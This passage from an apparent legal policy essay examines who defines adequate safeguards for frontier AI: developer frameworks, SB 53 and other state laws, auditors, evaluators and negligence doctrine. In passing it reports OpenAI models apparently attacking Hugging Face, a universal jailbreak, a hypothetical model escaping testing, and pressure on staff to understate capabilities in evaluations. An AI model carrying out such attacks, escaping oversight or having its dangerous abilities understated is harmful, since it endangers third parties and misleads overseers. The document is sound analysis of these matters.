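The larger problem with OpenAI's reading is that it made the safeguards depend on the ability OpenAI was less able to measure. OpenAI had three tests for cyber capability but admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The system card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That persistence falls short of OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which requires a model to carry out something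 like an entire attack without direction, but it makes the model's lack of autonomy less obvious.

California has not publicly resolved the question. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In early October, it served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks, but the California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's November lawsuit centers on the Hugging Face attack and, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), relies on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

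### Who can interpret a developer's framework

OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Its decision can settle a disagreement inside the company but does not bind a court. The attorney general has to interpret the framework when deciding whether to sue, and a judge would then decide whether that interpretation was right. The Midas Project can publish its own reading but cannot sue for SB 53's penalties. Gallagher points out that no independent body resolves such disputes before a model's release.

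Courts face a similar problem when a federal agency interprets its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said judges should consider deferring to the agency only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves. The agency's reading must also be reasonable and reflect its considered judgment, rather than a convenient position for a lawsuit. A developer has a weaker claim to deference than an agency, because it has no public mandate and the text it would be interpreting is meant to restrain it.

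The timing of OpenAI's note would be awkward even under a test as generous as the one for agencies, because OpenAI published the note alongside the model whose release it helped to justify. But OpenAI published it before the Midas Project made its allegation, and admitted that the wording could give a different impression. A judge might see the note as an honest clarification or as a late change to the rule.

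If OpenAI had amended its framework, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Calling the change a clarification avoids that step. This gives developers a reason to reinterpret their frameworks rather than amend them, especially when a model is ready for release.

Without a ruling, OpenAI will continue to use its own interpretation. The attorney general may have stayed silent because of limited staff, other priorities or a confidential investigation. But a lawyer at another company with a similar clause can cite a leading developer's interpretation and say that no official has rejected it. Grievance procedures gained their reputation as legally safe in much the same way.

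### Separate documents for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, written for legal compliance. The company designates this new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's guide to managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new framework repeats the definitions of High and Critical cyber capability almost word for word, calling them Tier 2 and Tier 3. But it omits the older document's requirement for misalignment safeguards at High and its promise to halt development at Critical. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels unless it adds more of them. If GPT-5.3-Codex had been released under the new framework, the Midas Project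 would have had no specific clause to rely on.

The new framework is stronger in other ways. It uses SB 53's lower thresholds for deaths and damage, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not main categories in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also describes the two documents as jointly setting out OpenAI's practices. The attorney general could therefore argue that the detailed promises in one help define what is "appropriate" under the other. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to both.

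OpenAI's safety staff can propose changes to the new framework, but its legal department oversees those changes and decides which are needed to keep the framework "state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose." This is a mild example of managerialization. Whether the company's protections are adequate is a technical and ethical question, but here lawyers manage it as part of regulatory compliance.

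Gallagher reports that Anthropic had already made a similar division. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's account, the compliance document is much thinner and defines risk levels without attaching binding mitigations to them.

Together, these documents are the best evidence so far that developers promise less when the state can enforce the promise. Both companies kept detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and used looser language in the document that the law requires them to follow. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend this, since the state would struggle to prove that a company had not acted "appropriately".

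But companies also have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. California requires a framework to cover ten topics, and OpenAI wrote its new one to meet European requirements as well. A company may also want to revise its internal policy more often than its legal filing. Outsiders have not seen the legal advice behind these documents, so they cannot tell how much of the vagueness was deliberate.

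### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a threshold and the company could not provide the necessary safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The change could look like an effort to avoid liability because it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

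The evidence for that explanation is weak. If SB 53 already required Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, removing a promise from the voluntary policy would not have changed the company's main legal duty. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the company's own account, and the ban on misleading statements may have given it another reason to drop a promise it might not keep. Still, Anthropic would have had the same commercial motive without SB 53.

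Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described a different problem. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Karnofsky's account suggests that a strict promise can weaken without any change to its wording. If reaching a threshold would stop a valuable product, employees have a reason to run another test or choose a more forgiving scoring rule. A looser promise might make it easier to report dangerous abilities honestly, although the report would have fewer consequences. Raising the legal penalties for crossing a threshold would increase the pressure on whoever decides whether a model has crossed it, which is a problem if that person works for the developer.

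Gallagher predicts that rules written by developers will converge on the weakest version. Anthropic's revision gives some support to that view, because the company explicitly blamed competition. But a developer may decide that a threshold has been reached and accept the consequences, as OpenAI did later in 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The July attack on Hugging Face raised the question of whether an OpenAI model had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

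Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading of the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework covered the attack. But he acknowledged to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The phrase might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the Critical threshold. If they did, the framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

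In August, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was also preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI identified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It first released the model to a limited set of organizations and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

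OpenAI's labelling of Astra is good evidence that a developer's own threshold can affect its decisions. The company accepted a label that invited scrutiny and restricted what it could sell, although the wording left it room to argue that Astra was only High. It is less clear how much the threshold itself contributed, because one of OpenAI's systems had just attacked another business, and the company might have restricted Astra even without a written framework.

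OpenAI also kept control over which safeguards the Critical level would require. The 2025 framework had not yet specified them, and the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. By August, it was revising the framework while developing a model that the new version could cover. It therefore had a commercial interest in which safeguards it decided would allow work to continue.

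The release could influence how courts judge other developers. If a competitor later gave everyone access to a model with similar abilities and someone used it to attack a hospital, the victim's lawyers could point out that OpenAI had restricted access to those abilities to a small group of testers. A judge might conclude that reasonable care for such a model includes restricting access. OpenAI's interpretation of its own threshold would then help set the standard for a competitor that had never adopted that threshold, and in this case the standard would be stricter than the competitor would have chosen.

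## Standards bodies, auditors and evaluators as sources of definition

A judge who does not want to use a developer's own thresholds needs a definition from someone else. Standards bodies, auditors and outside evaluators could supply one, but most of them currently either restate developers' definitions in more general terms or check whether a developer followed its own. The European Union has gone further by naming risks that every participating company must assess, though it still lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

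### How the wording of a threshold spread

OpenAI's High threshold treats a model as dangerous if it helps a novice make a known weapon, but OpenAI did not develop this idea alone. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test for ways a model could lower the barriers to making biological or chemical weapons, among other dangers. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that defined some of the models it covered by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts". OpenAI published the first version of its framework two months later. Officials and companies had worked on the July commitments together, so the public texts cannot show who first proposed the phrase about lowering barriers.

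Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in the same month as the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's 2025 technical reports describe how developers approach thresholds and safeguards, but they do not set a level of danger that every member must use. The members are the companies that write the frameworks, so the Forum mostly puts their separate practices into shared terms. Those terms could still matter in court, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a lawyer who needs to prove the consensus would naturally look at the Forum's papers.

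The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has a wider range of contributors because it invites public comment on its drafts. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, covers how an organization manages AI. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies, to the committee responsible for the standard. An organization seeking certification sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then shows that it has a system for applying them.

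Both documents therefore provide a procedure for deciding how much danger is too much, but leave the decision to the developer. A developer could follow either one and keep its existing thresholds. This is sensible in a general standard, which has to suit a hospital's scheduling software as well as a frontier model. But a court that accepted an ISO certificate as proof of adequate safeguards would be relying on the developer's own view of what was adequate.

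### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, changed more of the substance. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission, and nearly a thousand people and organizations took part. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which gave them more access than most participants, but they did not control the text.

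The Code requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For weapons, the Code kept the idea that a model could lower barriers but applied it to malicious actors in general, and added the possibility that a model could make an attack more harmful. A model that helped only trained virologists might therefore fall below OpenAI's High threshold and still pose a risk that the Code requires the company to address.

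OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European requirements, suggests that an outside definition can change a company's documents. It added two of the Code's risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as main categories. The document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so if California ever penalizes the company for breaking a promise about manipulation, the state may be enforcing a category that OpenAI adopted because of European requirements.

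The Code is less demanding about where a company sets its risk limits. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must define those levels in measurable terms, based at least partly on what the model can do, and allow a margin for error. These requirements would rule out a framework in which a company promised only to apply mitigations it considered appropriate, but two companies could still set their limits at very different levels of danger.

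Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties. But signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory's safeguards are too weak. Only a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates that presumption. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

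### What an Illinois auditor will audit

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting principles that the company did not write. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first American law to require audits of frontier developers, but it contains no equivalent principles for safety. From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section that requires it to publish and follow a framework. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover matters like gathering evidence and staying independent, but they do not determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

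Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. This is an improvement on self-reporting. Edelman's research found that some judges accepted a grievance procedure without asking whether anyone used it. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a procedure is used, but the developer would still decide what the procedure is intended to do.

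In the invented example from the discussion of the state statutes, an auditor would record a material deviation by Northgate, which broke a detailed promise. Lowfield kept a much looser promise, so it could publish a clean report unless the auditor decided that Lowfield's framework was too vague to count as one. Readers might take that report as independent confirmation that Lowfield's model was safe, even though it was more dangerous than Northgate's.

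SB 315 calls for outside judgment in a few places. The audited section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to consider whether a company's public claims were reasonable. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. A developer could fail that part even if its framework did not cover staffing.

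SB 315 does not describe good controls, and lawyers have begun to suggest what they might be. Latham & Watkins suggest that they could include a chief AI safety officer, oversight by the board or a committee, written procedures for escalating serious incidents, and periodic internal reviews, none of which appears in the statute. The advice is reasonable, and some of these measures may make companies safer. It also closely resembles professionals' early advice about grievance procedures. If most developers appoint a chief safety officer before 2028, auditors may begin to treat not having one as a deficiency.

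The auditor's independence also has limits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the following year. With so few developers to audit, losing one client could cost a specialist firm much of its income. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

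Auditors will see more than the public does, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who want to know why an auditor reached a conclusion may therefore lack some of the evidence.

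### California's rules for auditors

California does not require frontier developers to undergo audits, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about auditors. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin, anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register.

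Under AB 1405, registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that appropriate ones exist. They must also tell the state which standards they use, such as those of NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. Since those standards largely leave risk limits to each organization, an auditor who follows them may end up judging the developer by the developer's own framework. The audit report must also describe whether the company has followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope, which again measures the company against rules it wrote itself.

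According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, a coalition of business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill would impose audits before comprehensive standards and qualified auditors existed. The final law does not itself require anyone to have an audit, which answers part of the objection. The rest is still a good argument, because auditors without an outside standard have to find one elsewhere, and the most readily available is that of the company they are auditing.

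AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to list any material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access, and to suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. An auditor might, for example, have checked whether a developer ran its evaluations but not whether the evaluations could detect a dangerous ability. A judge could see this by reading the whole report, but not by only noting that an audit had taken place.

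AB 1405's requirements are easier for accountants to meet than for other auditors. A licensed accounting firm can satisfy the independence rules by following its own profession's standards, and can satisfy the reporting rules in much the same way if it covers the required subjects. Accounting firms know how to test whether a company follows its procedures. If they come to do most of the audits, "adequate safeguards" could increasingly mean well-documented safeguards. Auditors who specialize in attacking models might instead ask how quickly they could get past the safeguards.

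### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed giving outside bodies much more authority. The government would license private organizations to certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from negligence and other tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, so that different technical standards could be tried at the same time.

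Ball mainly worried about who would otherwise write the law. If liability remained the default, he argued, the first real standards would come from judges and juries with no particular expertise. They would answer whichever questions their cases happened to raise, and one bad ruling could hold back American developers for months.

Ball gives a historical example of a private body changing the law for an industry it was not part of. In 1964, the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and scholars, endorsed strict liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer could be liable however careful it had been. Most states adopted the rule within a few years. Ball is wary of the rule's effects, but the episode shows that courts will accept a definition written by outsiders, even one much harsher than an industry would choose.

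Certifiers of AI developers would be in a different position because developers would be their customers. A certifier that asked too much could lose business to a more lenient one. Ball included safeguards against this, and the government could set strict requirements for licenses. But the protection from lawsuits would stop juries from finding that a certifier's standard was too weak, at least in cases of customer misuse. The protection would not cover everything, and Ball thought few people would dispute that a developer should face liability if its model escaped from testing and defrauded strangers.

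California considered a broader version of this bargain. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a bill before the committee that April would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers. A developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. Ball's protection applied only to misuse by customers.

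The committee's staff were skeptical, arguing that immunity reduces the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The attorney general would have had to judge a certifier's independence without any set threshold, could not have changed the certifier's plan, and would have relied on the certifier to audit its own independence each year. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to help run the safe harbor. It told the committee that only a handful of bodies would be qualified to become certifiers and that it was one of them. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, though neither his position nor Fathom's interest makes the idea wrong.

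SB 813 changed twice more before Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the version heard in July, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the criteria | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Private certifiers, under plans approved by the attorney general | Certification defeats most injury and property claims |
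| July 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself |
| Signed, September 2026 | A state agency, advised by working groups, for auditors; auditors propose their own metrics for models | An audit is relevant but not conclusive; failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself |

The July version came closest to an independent definition of an adequate safeguard. Its commission would have included two representatives of AI businesses, an academic, members representing civil society and workers, the head of the state's accountancy board, and the attorney general. The commission would have written "advanced safety standards" with criteria for judging whether safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and AI safety groups supported it. The law that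 Newsom signed includes neither the commission nor its standards.

Under the signed law, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". These organizations have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and metrics they propose to use, so one could submit a test that no developer wrote. But developers do not have to hire a verification organization, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

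Under SB 813, the agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Competitors may stop one company from writing its own methods into the criteria, but they are less likely to challenge an assumption they all share. The agency may also consult consumer and labor groups, but the bill does not guarantee them a place in the working groups.

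SB 813, as signed, creates neither a presumption nor a safe harbor. In a suit alleging that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". SB 1047 used almost the same words about a developer's safety protocol, but it directed courts to consider the protocol's quality. SB 813 refers only to the fact of the audit and does not direct courts to consider the auditor's findings.

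A careful judge would still ask what the auditor found and how the developer responded. If the developer had ignored serious weaknesses that the auditor reported, the audit would help the plaintiff. But SB 813 allows a judge to treat the audit itself as evidence of care, which would be deference in Edelman's sense. Lawmakers could have reduced that risk by making the auditor's findings and the developer's response to them relevant.

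Other legislatures are considering similar arrangements. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan pair of federal legislators released a draft bill under which the government would license verification organizations and large developers would hire them for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. If Congress also supplied the criteria for those audits, American auditors would have the outside standard that SB 315 lacks.

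### What outside evaluators may decide

Unlike auditors, evaluators test the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, have both tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither can license a model or prohibit its release. They run their tests and draw conclusions as they see fit, but the developer decides how to respond to the results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex even though the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak.

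The federal government has expanded this work. Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review process for new frontier models. A developer that refused review could face political pressure but would keep the legal right to release its model.

METR, the nonprofit that compared developers' frameworks, also depends on developers for early access to models. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was not its usual arrangement, and the requirement does not prove that OpenAI changed any findings. A company that controls access can also influence which model an evaluator sees and how long the evaluator has to test it.

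Evaluators can invent their own measures, so access does not determine everything. METR, for example, chose the tasks and the method for its time horizon estimates. A court could use such a measure to check a developer's claim that its model lacked autonomy. Someone would still have to decide how long a time horizon is too dangerous, and METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that answer could depend on scoring.

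Developers themselves have proposed giving evaluators a stronger role. The Assembly committee quotes a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. The proposal goes further than the Illinois audit because the evaluator could report that a developer had fully followed its own framework and still underestimated the danger.

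In an essay published at the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release if the model failed high safety standards. He compared this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's authority over aircraft. But the agency has long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, investigators criticized how that delegation had worked. Even a regulator with full legal authority may depend on a company's engineers to explain which tests matter.

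Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could watch staff make decisions and notice when nobody ran an evaluation, which an annual auditor might miss. But they would face a similar difficulty, because they would learn about the model from the people who built it and might gradually adopt their view of which risks deserve attention. Much would depend on whether the evaluators could choose their own questions and report to someone outside the company without its permission.

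### People who move between organizations

The professionals who work on frontier AI are a much smaller group than the personnel officers in Edelman's account, and some helped design the rules before joining a company or agency that must apply them.

Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who helped lead the state's earlier report on frontier AI policy, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen has moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who served on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

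Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California's early choices, including how detailed safety frameworks should be, will influence for years how the state manages AI risks. People who worked together on how much detail to require may now bring similar answers to a developer and a state agency. If a company's lawyer and a regulator both consider a certain level of detail normal, neither may see a reason to ask a court about it.

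These moves can bring ideas into companies as well as out of them, and they are not evidence of bias. A former judge may persuade a developer to take a legal duty more seriously, and an official who understands evaluations may be less likely to accept a weak one. To find out whether these moves affect the law, researchers would have to compare frameworks and official guidance from before and after them, and nobody has yet published such a comparison.

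An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 could have slowed this movement among auditors by barring them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars the people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as they finish.

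## Reasonable care in negligence law: industry custom and internal policies

A jury can find a developer negligent even if no agency, auditor or industry body has set a standard. It must decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the judge's instructions usually add little to that phrase, so jurors need something to compare the developer with. They may consider what other developers do, what the developer said it would do, and whether it complied with statutes and published standards, but the law does not give all of this evidence the same weight.

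### Industry custom

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing the Weather Bureau's storm warning by radio, but neither of these two had a working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand accepted that most tug owners did not supply radios, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. He reasoned that a reliable set cost little, and that courts, rather than the trade, must ultimately decide what care requires.

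The ruling was strictly about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts and scholars have treated it as the leading statement on custom in negligence law. The trial judge had reached the same result for a different reason. He thought carrying a radio was already an almost universal practice on coastal tugs. Two judges therefore drew different conclusions about the custom from the same evidence.

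The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, gives the modern rule. Following a custom is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may find otherwise in either case. Even if every developer tests its models once before release, a plaintiff can argue that they should all test twice.

That plaintiff would have a hard case, because jurors may doubt that every company in a technical field has made the same mistake. Their doubt is more reasonable when the likely victims are customers, who can switch to a safer company, than when they are strangers. The severe risks that safety frameworks address fall mostly on strangers. For example, a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer.

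The rule also developed in trades where no single firm could change the custom much. A tug owner who went without a radio barely affected what the average tug carried. In a field of five developers, one that drops a round of testing changes the practice of a fifth of the field, and can later cite the weaker custom in its defense. The small number of firms can also help a plaintiff. Hand noted that one tug line supplied its boats with radios, which helped show that the precaution was practical. The most careful developer could provide the same kind of evidence against the others.

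### The medical exception

When a patient sues a doctor, most courts have traditionally let professional custom set the standard of care. A doctor who did what competent colleagues usually do will generally win, and the patient normally needs another doctor to testify that the defendant fell short. The reasoning is that jurors cannot judge treatment for themselves, and that doctors' training and duties to patients make their shared practices fairly trustworthy.

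*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the best-known departure from this rule. Barbara Helling lost much of her vision to glaucoma, which her eye doctors did not test for until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because the disease was rare at that age. The Washington Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap, simple and harmless. Few courts followed the decision, and the state legislature tried to undo it the next year. Deference to medical custom has since weakened, and a substantial minority of states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done.

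Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi among the scholars who want a similar professional standard for AI. The argument for such a standard has some force, because a juror is no better able to assess a biological weapons evaluation than a glaucoma test.

But frontier AI lacks most of what makes medical custom trustworthy. Doctors need a license, owe duties directly to their patients, and learn their profession at schools that the defendant does not own. There are hundreds of thousands of doctors, so a patient can usually find one with no connection to the defendant. AI engineers need no license and work for the company whose conduct is in question.

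A malpractice rule would also make the plaintiff depend heavily on expert witnesses, who Ramakrishnan argues may be hard to find. Former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organizations that test models. He thinks many of these former employees probably still hold shares in the developers and have friends there. The organizations also need the developers' permission to examine new models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Under a strict malpractice rule, a plaintiff who could not find a willing expert would usually lose before trial.

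The ordinary rule from *The T.J. Hooper* therefore suits frontier AI better, but it does not solve the shortage of witnesses. A plaintiff who claims that the whole industry tests too little still needs someone to explain what better testing would look like, and jurors may hear most of the technical evidence from people who helped create the custom.

Medicine once had a similar problem because doctors were reluctant to testify against one another. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. The California Supreme Court let him rely on the injury itself as evidence of negligence, a kind of inference called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

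Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine for AI. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further proof that it had been careless. The developer could still present evidence of its precautions. In a stronger version of the doctrine, it would have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

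This would let some plaintiffs reach a jury without first proving what the industry does. It would help less when a model works as intended and a criminal misuses it, because the harm is then weak evidence that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable. Many of the dangers that safety frameworks cover involve such misuse, including help with biological weapons.

### A company's own policies

Courts using a malfunction doctrine would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests, among other options, counting behavior that goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model. Developers publish some of these intentions, as Anthropic does in its "constitution" for Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A court could compare a model's behavior with these documents, but developers might then make them vaguer. Ramakrishnan partly guards against this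 by including intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have.

Product liability law already uses a similar test. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. But the manufacturer cannot protect itself by designing a worse product, because courts have a separate test for dangerous designs. A company's own specification can therefore count against it without becoming a defense.

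Judges are more cautious about policies that tell employees how to behave. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer, Ruth Ann Wright, slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store and used the company's employee manual as evidence. The trial judge told the jury that the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognized as ordinary care. Wright won, but the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It said that a company may ask more of its employees than the law does. Even if Wal-Mart believed that its rules described ordinary care, the jury had to apply an objective standard rather than the company's opinion.

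States differ on how much use a jury can make of a defendant's internal rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court allowed jurors to treat an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. New York's highest court was stricter in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), where it said that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. If an AI developer broke a commitment in its safety framework, the breach could therefore help a plaintiff more in California than in New York.

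The main reason for caution is that using a company's own policies as the standard of care punishes careful companies and would lead others to promise less. Of the two invented developers, Northgate would lose a negligence suit for releasing its model a week early, while Lowfield, which promised little, would have broken none of its own rules.

This worry is sometimes exaggerated, because companies also write safety rules to prevent accidents and satisfy insurers, and the frontier AI statutes now require large developers to have a framework. But the risk is real, since OpenAI and Anthropic already use looser language in their legal compliance documents than in their voluntary policies.

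Courts can reduce the problem by admitting a policy for a narrower purpose. If a developer promises a second round of testing in its framework, the promise suggests that it knew one round could miss something and thought another was feasible. Such evidence helps a jury decide what was reasonable. The judge can tell jurors that the promise does not itself set the legal standard, so Northgate could still argue that waiting another week would have added little. Lowfield would also have to defend its decision, because the jury would judge the release and its risks rather than the wording of its framework.

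SB 53 complicates this approach, because a large developer that violates its framework also violates a statute. In California, violating a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the legislature meant to prevent that kind of harm and protect people like the victim. A plaintiff could argue that a developer was presumptively negligent if it skipped an evaluation it had promised. The developer would reply that the legislature never required that particular evaluation and allowed only the attorney general to enforce the act. If courts accepted the plaintiff's argument, a developer's promise would have far more legal force than Wal-Mart's manual, and developers would have another reason to promise less.

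The plaintiff would also need to show that the broken promise caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, she would have to show that running it would probably have led the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A policy that helps prove carelessness may therefore also help prove causation.

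A developer that improves its policies after an accident has some protection. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs or new precautions after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent before it, since companies might otherwise delay these improvements. The rule usually does not stop the victim of a later accident at another company from citing those precautions, so one developer's response to an incident can become evidence of what its competitors should have done.

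### Compliance with statutes and voluntary standards

Following a statute is also normally evidence of care rather than a complete defense. Legislatures often set minimum requirements, and a careful company may need to do more when it knows about a danger the statute does not address. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has specified otherwise.

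Compliance with SB 53 should carry particularly little weight as evidence of reasonable care. When a car maker meets a federal braking standard, a jury learns something about its brakes. But SB 53 sets no minimum for safeguards, so a jury would still have to find out what the developer promised in its framework and whether that was enough.

Courts use voluntary standards in a similar way. Van der Merwe and his coauthors say that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that voluntary AI standards already have legal force and that many developers may already be breaching their duty of care.

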